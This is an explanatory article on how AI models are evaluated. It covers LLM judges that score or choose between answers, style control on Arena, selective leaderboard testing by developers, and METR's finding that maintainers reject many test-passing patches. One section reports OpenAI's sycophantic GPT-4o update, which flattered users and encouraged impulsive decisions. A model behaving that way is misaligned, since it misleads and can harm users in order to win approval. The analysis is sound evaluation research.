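Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the form of the question affects a comparison between systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The resulting rating-trained and choice-trained systems differed only in how they selected answers. Crowd workers compared both systems and plain Alpaca against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

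When the workers chose between answers, plain Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9%. The rating-trained system had 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and the choice-trained system had 45.1%, a gain of 11.2. When workers rated the answers separately, the rating-trained system gained 5 points over plain Alpaca and the choice-trained system about 4. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 evaluated the answers.

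The result is better described as a 6-point lead that disappeared than as a reversal. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the difference between 5 and 4 is too small to show that the order changed. A developer would have had a reason to pick the choice-trained system only when evaluating by choices, not by ratings. Each system also did relatively better under the form of feedback used to train it, which suggests that a reward model learns to favor the qualities that score well under that form.

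### A formal definition of conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, turned this kind of contradiction into a standard measure. Let S(x) and S(y) be a judge's scores for answers x and y. Let C be 1 if the judge chooses x in a direct comparison, −1 if it chooses y, and 0 if it declares a tie. The pair is inconsistent when

(S(x) > S(y) and C ≤ 0), or (S(x) < S(y) and C ≥ 0), or (S(x) = S(y) and C ≠ 0).

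The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that meet this condition. Like the 58% for GPT-3.5, it includes pairs that tie in one form but not the other, so it does not measure how often the winner changes.

Wang and colleagues measured the conflict ratio on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 questions. On a five-point scale, the ratio was 36.65% for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest judge, 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B and 27.95% for GPT-4o. These rates are well below GPT-3.5's 58%, probably because the team balanced the answers evenly across rating levels, which leaves fewer close pairs. Training for one kind of task may also make a judge less consistent. A version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained in mathematical reasoning had a conflict ratio of 58.75%, about twice that of the ordinary version.

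### Coarse scales turn differences into ties

Suppose a judge can place answers precisely on a scale from 1 to 10 but reports only whole numbers. Two answers worth 7.6 and 8.4 both receive an 8. Two answers worth 8.4 and 8.6 receive an 8 and a 9, even though they are closer in quality than the first pair.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much information is lost this way. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by choosing the better answer or calling a tie. Landesberg checked both sets of judgments against a quality value stored with each answer in the data set.

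| | Scoring | Choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of possible improvement gained | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures how well the judge picks the better answer. If random picks average 0.50 in quality and perfect picks average 0.70, gaining 21.1% of the possible improvement raises the average to about 0.54, and gaining 61.2% raises it to about 0.62.

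GPT-5 could usually tell two answers apart even when it gave them the same score. On 3,662 pairs, its scores tied although the stored values differed. When it had to compare those same answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the stored values were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raise the figures in both columns a little.

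A longer scale does not automatically solve the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. Wang and colleagues therefore combined a longer scale with a different way of reading the score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge that writes "4" may have given considerable probability to 3 or 5. Their method, also called TrustJudge, first asks for a score on a 100-point scale. It then reads the probability of each possible score, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average score. It converts that average back to the original scale.

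The effect is easiest to see on a five-point scale. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the second a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the average is 4.4 for the first and 3.6 for the second.

TrustJudge treats choices in a similar way, adding up the probability of each verdict over both orders and taking the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 40%, B 55% and a tie 5% when B comes first. The usual rule records a tie because the two orders disagree. The totals are 110 for A, 75 for B and 15 for a tie, so TrustJudge records a win for A. An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order in which the text is more predictable to the judge. Both versions also reduce cycles among preferences.

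| Judge | Conflicts with whole-number scores | With G-Eval | With TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

G-Eval, an older method that also weights scores by their probabilities, already achieves 74% to 95% of the reduction in conflicts. Even after the full repair, 15% to 29% of pairs remain in conflict, so rounding explains only part of the conflict.

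A lower conflict ratio also doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate. Random decimals would break ties too, and they would agree with a decisive choice half the time. When Wang and colleagues compared the scores with reference scores, TrustJudge's were closer in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale. The repaired choices improved more clearly, with agreement with the reference verdicts rising from 72.06% to 78.91% for the smallest judge, though only from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B.

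Some providers do not reveal their models' probabilities, and repeated scoring can replace them, but the gain may be small. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts with four candidate answers each. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Choices turn slight leanings into verdicts

Choosing has the opposite weakness, in that it can make a tiny difference look decisive. Suppose a judge favours model A over model B by 55% to 45% on each of 100 prompts. If it always reports the likelier verdict, A wins all 100, and the best-fitting gap in Bradley–Terry ratings is infinite. If its verdicts instead vary with those odds, A wins about 55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. On a 10-point scale, the same preference might appear as average scores of 8.05 and 7.95. The win rate alone does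 not show whether A won each comparison narrowly or easily.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of strong answers to 29 questions. Each judge chose between the answers in each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the difference across questions was not statistically significant for either judge. Yet when asked to choose, both judges regularly picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that asking a judge to choose can exaggerate differences between answers or even create them.

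The evidence that choosing creates differences between answers is weak, because the test pooled all 29 questions. If one set of answers were better on half the questions and worse on the rest, the test could show no overall difference even though every pair had a better answer. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 in a single pair would be three times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. The answers also averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, leaving little room for the better one to score higher.

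The study better supports the claim that you can't tell much about the size of a difference from one verdict. On average, 13.6% of a judge's 50 choices on a pair went against its own majority for that pair. The figure was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions and zero on eight or ten, depending on the judge, but a single choice doesn't show which kind of question it came from.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. Both answers followed all three, but GPT-4 had rewritten one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models were told to judge the pairs on formatting alone. They gave both answers the same score on 85% to 93% of pairs, but when asked to choose between the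 answers, they declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length.

### Seeing both answers changes what counts

A judge may weigh an answer's qualities differently when it sees another answer beside it. This could explain why a judge would reverse a clear preference, which rounding and exaggeration do not. To test this, Bansal and colleagues had annotators see both answers together and rate each from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings conflicted with ratings of the same answers seen separately. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the scale alone can't explain the conflict. Some of it may be ordinary variation, because two rounds of separate ratings would not match perfectly either.

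The team also asked some workers for their reasons. In one case, workers comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers rating them separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for seeming to ignore the task. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with workers favouring density when they rate and accuracy when they choose, so the study doesn't establish which quality workers favour under each method.

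Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing replies draws a judge towards surface features. In one of their examples, the task is to find the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One reply gives the wrong answer, 2x + 5, in a friendly full sentence, and the other is just the correct answer, "4x + 5". A judge that sees only the friendly reply has little to assess except the mathematics. When the judge compares the two, the friendly reply's tone and completeness also count in its favour.

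The team tested five judges on 319 pairs of answers from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not. All five judges were more accurate when they scored the answers separately than when they chose between them. The researchers then read the explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws of the answer it chose. Comparing the answers apparently changed how much a flaw affected the judge's decision, even when the judge had identified it.

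In PRePair, their remedy, the judge writes a short assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then receives both answers and both assessments and chooses between the answers. Developers can reuse stored assessments, so they don't have to reassess every old answer when they add a new opponent. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human label, on the adversarial pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

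| Judge | Adversarial: scoring | Adversarial: choosing | Adversarial: PRePair | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: choosing | Ordinary: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

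To test whether reading the answers separately made the difference, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the same two assessments with both answers in view. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs was then 37.6%, against 54.2% with PRePair, and GPT-4o-mini's was 68.7%, against 78.1%. This is the best evidence that seeing the answers side by side itself affects the verdict. GPT-4o was equally accurate both ways, and its choices were only 2 points less accurate than its scores to begin with, so stronger judges may be less vulnerable.

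### Which form is right more often?

Scoring did better on the adversarial pairs, but on the ordinary pairs in the same table choosing did better by 5 to 17 points for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores beat its choices by 12.6 points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that when neither answer is designed to mislead, comparison gives the judge useful context. Part of choosing's advantage may also come from rounding. On MT-Bench the team used the scores as the judge wrote them, so many pairs could tie, while on the adversarial pairs it used probability-weighted averages.

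The main argument against asking judges to choose is that style sways them more than when they score. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had another model rewrite the one the judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judges chose and about 9% when they scored. The effect was similar across the types of rewrite and for judges with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

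These figures probably overstate the advantage of scoring. MT-Bench measures the general quality of answers, and a more confident or polite answer may be better for some readers. The test also lacked a neutral rewrite to show how often verdicts change after any rewording. Finally, scoring seldom separates close answers, so it misses many small changes, whether or not they matter. The same insensitivity may have protected scores from a change of tone and kept GPT-5's scores from reflecting real differences.

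The formatting test avoids the first of these problems because tone was irrelevant by design. When one answer broke an instruction and the other did not, choosing and scoring both usually identified the better answer. Giving the faulty answer an assertive tone made choices much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate as before. This is a good reason to prefer scoring for tasks with an explicit standard.

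Results also depend on how many answers the judge must evaluate. In a small test by Landesberg, the judge had to pick the best of four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. Scoring worked better for both judges. GPT-4.1-mini gained 26.2% of the possible improvement by scoring and 12.3% by comparing, over 100 prompts. GPT-5 gained 79.8% and 68.6%, over 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. The margins are uncertain with so few prompts, but the result shows that an advantage on isolated pairs need not carry over to larger sets of answers.

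*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) found neither scoring nor choosing to be better overall. Twelve open models judged counterspeech, or replies that challenge hateful posts, on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use, under three kinds of prompt. The researchers converted each model's scores into preferences, then compared these and the model's direct choices with expert judgements. The difference between the two methods was not significant for replies to the same post (p = 0.073) or to different posts (p = 0.188).

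That average combines judges that behaved very differently. Four of the twelve models gave the lowest score to every reply in almost every setting, so their scores could not rank anything. Models that used more of the scale sometimes did better by scoring. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores agreed with the experts more than its direct choices did (κ of 0.353 against 0.245), a significant difference. However, the experts only scored the replies, and the researchers derived the expert preferences from those scores. About half of the resulting pairs for the same post were ties, which puts any judge that rarely declares a tie at a disadvantage. If the experts had chosen between replies directly, the comparison might have favoured choosing.

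Most of these studies measure verdicts on single pairs, but Tripathi and colleagues also looked at rankings. They had Llama-3.3-70B judge six models' MT-Bench answers both by choosing between them and by scoring them, and calculated Elo ratings from each method. They then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in each ranking to sound more assertive. When the judge chose between answers, the bottom three (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) all climbed considerably. When it scored them, the bottom three moved less. But those three included GPT-4, a much stronger model than Alpaca-13B, so the ranking based on scores was more stable but not obviously more accurate.

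For a leaderboard, ties from a coarse scale are usually a less serious problem than a judge's preference for a particular tone. Ties favour neither model, and more prompts can compensate for them, but a preference for tone keeps helping the same model and so does not average out.

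## Why do votes reward length and style?

A voter on Arena reads two whole answers and presses one button, so the vote reflects everything the voter noticed, including whether the facts seemed right, how much the answer covered, how easy it was to skim and whether the tone was pleasant. Some voters like a well-laid-out answer. Others asked about something they don't know and can't check the facts, so they take the layout as a clue to quality. A long reply with headings and bold terms looks like an expert's work, and the contrast is easy to see beside a plain reply. RSI Arena's voters usually picked the longer answer.

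Length and style affect fixed-answer and unit-test scores only when they break the required format. A one-line reply gets the same mark as a page of headings and bullet points that ends in the same option. Comments in a program, and any explanation around it, don't affect whether it passes unit tests. An LLM judge reads the whole answer, as a voter does, so length and style can sway it too.

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, surprised many people by ranking near the top of Arena. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to the model's habit of using lists and line breaks, and partly to a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing slightly too many requests. Refusals are a difference in substance, but vote totals don't separate their effect from that of layout.

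### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Style control is an attempt to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the group that ran Arena at the time, introduced it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In the ordinary model, the log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal the difference between two ratings, a − b. Style control adds four terms:

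log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄.

The z values describe how the two answers in a particular vote differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. The g values are the weights that voters appear to give those differences. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

and LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

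The fit chooses the ratings and the weights together. The resulting style-controlled ratings predict who would win if every z were zero.

Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times, and length is the only feature. For simplicity, let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

| | Votes | A wins | A's share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 520 | 65% | 0.62 |
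| B's answer is longer | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| All votes | 1,000 | 620 | 62% | 0.49 |

The plain model uses only the bottom row. Log-odds of 0.49, multiplied by 174, put A 85 points ahead. With the length term, the first two rows give two equations:

(a − b) + g = 0.62

(a − b) − g = 0

Adding them gives a − b = 0.31, so g is also 0.31. A's style-controlled lead is 54 points, which means A would win about 58% of comparisons between answers of equal length. A gained the other 31 points by writing the longer answer four times out of five.

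The calculation depends on the 200 prompts where A's answer was shorter. If A's answers had always been longer, these votes could not have separated A's quality from its length. The fit would have to estimate g from other pairs of models, assuming that extra length has the same effect for every model on every kind of prompt. That assumption sometimes fails. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site made plain Bradley–Terry ratings the default for its search leaderboard. Votes from a new source also favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, and in May 2026 Arena adjusted for both biases with the technique it uses for style.

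In the 2024 data, the weight for length was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of relative length was therefore worth about 43 rating points, enough for a model to win 56% of comparisons with an equal. The three formatting features were worth 3 to 5 points each. The adjustment moved some models a long way. (Models whose ratings are too close to separate can share a rank.)

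| Model | Rank from votes alone | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models tied for 6th moved to 4th, 11th and 18th, while the leader stayed 1st. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

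Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus by eight places, even though length has by far the largest weight. This is probably because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. When the fit leaves out length, the formatting terms pick up part of its effect, and the weight for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The combined adjustment is therefore easier to trust than any estimate of how many points a model gains from bullet points.

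### When length is a merit

The main objection to style control is that a longer answer may be longer because it is better. LMSYS raises this itself, with the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes the answer both longer and more useful. If A's longer answers won more often for this reason in the example above, then g includes the value of the explanations, and the adjustment has taken 31 points from A for being helpful. More votes of the same kind won't settle the matter. Researchers would have to vary the length while holding the substance fixed, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

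A style-controlled rating estimates only which model people would prefer if both wrote at the same length and in the same format. A company that will impose its own template and word limit needs to know that, but someone who will read the answers as they come may be better served by the plain rating. Arena now concedes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chat model has to communicate well. A model that drops ten places under style control probably ranked high because of habits that a user could change with one line of instructions, or because of explanations that the user would miss if they were cut.

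Style control can also remove too little, because counting tokens and headers doesn't capture warmth, enthusiasm or flattery. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to the number of emojis and to five grades of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They acknowledge that the same objection applies to their version, because cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

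### LLM judges and SOS-Bench

If LLM judges reward presentation as voters do, a developer can raise a model's score without making it more knowledgeable or safer. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in small models that various teams had built from Llama 3 8B. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items, all with known correct answers, and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took the LLM judge's scores from Arena-Hard, with one GPT-4 model as the judge and an older one as the fixed opponent.

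Feuer and colleagues scored three models before and after preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better and the other worse.

| First-stage training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
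| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. World knowledge fell in all three cases by more than the margin of error, which was about 0.5. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise. Safety improved by 5 points for the Magpie model and by less than 1 for the others. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that all three models had become much better.

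To find out what the judges were responding to, the team asked four of them for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models, the rank correlation with the overall verdict was 1.0 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.91 for correctness, 0.83 for safety and only 0.10 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style drove the overall verdicts, because correctness also correlated strongly and a judge that likes an answer may rate it higher on every criterion.

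A second experiment gives better evidence because it tested one property of the answers at a time. The team changed that property in all of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

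The compressed answers were supposed to keep every factual claim, yet their scores fell almost five times as much as those of the answers with an error. Judges may have been lenient on errors partly because they didn't notice them. A developer who followed these scores would still have more reason to avoid short answers than to avoid errors.

Feuer and colleagues also compared public leaderboards for eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Arena's human votes, but at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. Eight models are too few to reliably distinguish either of the lower correlations from zero or from 0.81, so this comparison adds little to the evidence from the experiments.

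These results cover judges from 2023 and 2024 on one benchmark, and Feuer and colleagues warn against extending them to every LLM judge. Stronger judges may be harder to sway, as GPT-4o was in Jeong and colleagues' adversarial test.

More recent evidence about human voters supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. Software extracts the checkable claims from each answer, and AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality battle". By default, the ranking gives these battles a weight of 25% and human votes 75%. After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their human ratings. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as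 the weight on factuality increased.

The scoring rules may explain some of that weak correlation. An answer that makes no checkable claims can win or tie a factuality battle but can't lose it, which helps cautious answers, and voters dislike those. The correlation may also be weak because about 87% of claims in ordinary chat were true, which limits how much models can differ. Still, the finding fits the simple explanation that most voters don't check facts. Arena gives the example of a long answer that wins a vote because it seems comprehensive, even though it introduces errors.

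### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one people could download. Meta had entered a version it described as optimized for conversation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the chat version dropped from second to fifth with style control. The version that Meta actually released ranked 32nd in Arena's testing as of April 12. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* also ranks it 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and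 Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were much older.

The judging method caused the drop from second to fifth, since the answers and votes stayed the same. The drop to 32nd came mostly from swapping one model for another. It shows how many votes a developer can gain by tuning for conversation, but not how much of that gain was superficial. Style control at the time ignored emojis and tone, so it may have missed much of the chat version's appeal. The chat version may also have been more helpful in ways that voters were right to prefer. The Decoder points out that neighbouring models' scores often differed very little, so a drop of 30 places makes the gap in scores seem larger than it was.

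Meta denied training on test questions. Arena's rules did not forbid customized models, but Arena complained that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that puts a model on the leaderboard before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version.

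### Testing many versions and publishing the best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Companies could test models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the score they chose. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

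Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The luckiest of 27 measurements is on average about two standard errors too high. The table shows the expected inflation for identical variants.

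| Variants tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect in their simulation, where testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match the text.) LMArena, the company behind the site, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, close to the 14 in the table. It added that even this gain disappears as new votes arrive, because the chosen model is no more likely than any other to be lucky again.

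The two estimates differ because they include different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's side, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that its result depends on an arbitrary choice of spread. But real variants do differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each receives 3,000 votes, the best of 27 will measure about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points are real and would remain if the variant were rated again with fresh votes, while the other 4 are luck.

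Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. With so few votes, chance would produce a gap of about 17 points. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is roughly twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

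Arena regards that kind of gain as legitimate because helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. That is fair if the aim is to please Arena's voters, but "best" here means best at winning votes. If the variants differ mainly in tone and layout, a developer who picks the winner is selecting for tone and layout. Maverick is a likely example. In a plain Bradley–Terry ranking of votes that LMArena released in July 2025, Maverick's chat version still held ninth place months after its debut, longer than luck would have lasted.

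Selection also makes comparisons between companies less fair. In the example above, a developer whose variants averaged 30 points below a rival's single entry could still be expected to finish ahead. Singh and colleagues found private tests by Meta, Google and Amazon but none by academic labs, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that larger labs submit more variants because they build more models. But a small lab that doesn't have 27 candidates to submit still benefits less from the policy.

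The researchers proposed publishing every private score and capping the number of variants, for example at three per company at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal and still lets any developer test several variants. Since September 2025, however, it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the release. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but developers can still choose the variant that best suits voters' tastes.

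Private tests also give developers data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. A model can therefore become much better at one judged benchmark without a matching improvement elsewhere. Arena objected that an LLM judge, not human voters, scores Arena-Hard. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a model would climb on Arena itself.

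### When users liked a worse model

Developers also use preference signals internally. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, choices between answers and usage. Some expert testers who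 had talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A user who receives praise for a bad plan may well press thumbs-up, because any harm comes later. Ratings given on the spot, including Arena votes, can't reflect that harm, and adding voters or correcting for length wouldn't help.

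The account is OpenAI's own and includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good, because none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't show that tests can be trusted where votes mislead.

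## What do automatic scores miss, and what do they depend on?

Even for code, automatic scores depend on what the person who wrote the unit tests thought to check. Coding looks like the best case for automatic scoring because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but a program can pass and still be unfit for use, or fail even though it is correct.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

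For about two years, the standard test of AI models' programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a real bug report or request that a human programmer resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the model never sees, and the patch has to pass them all. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that everything else still works.

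In real projects, a maintainer, who is partly responsible for the project, also reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared maintainers' reviews with the automatic tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, accepting each one or requesting changes and giving a reason. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The tests had been passed by 265 of the patches, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check.

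METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The automatic scores needed no correction because every human patch passed the tests.

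After the correction for maintainers' inconsistency, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of attempts, or 33% after the correction. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected over 40% of the patches that passed, a share METR describes as roughly half.

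The correction is uncertain because 47 patches are too few to measure the 68% precisely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points, still substantial at the low end. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that their own projects had merged, which would raise the 68% and make the corrected gap look wider.

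The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the problem and some broke other code, both real faults that the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rates, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Counting only the models that were the best at their release, which excludes GPT-5, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed over time.

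It is harder to tell whether the ranking of the five models also changed. METR estimated each model's time horizon under both standards. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
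| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
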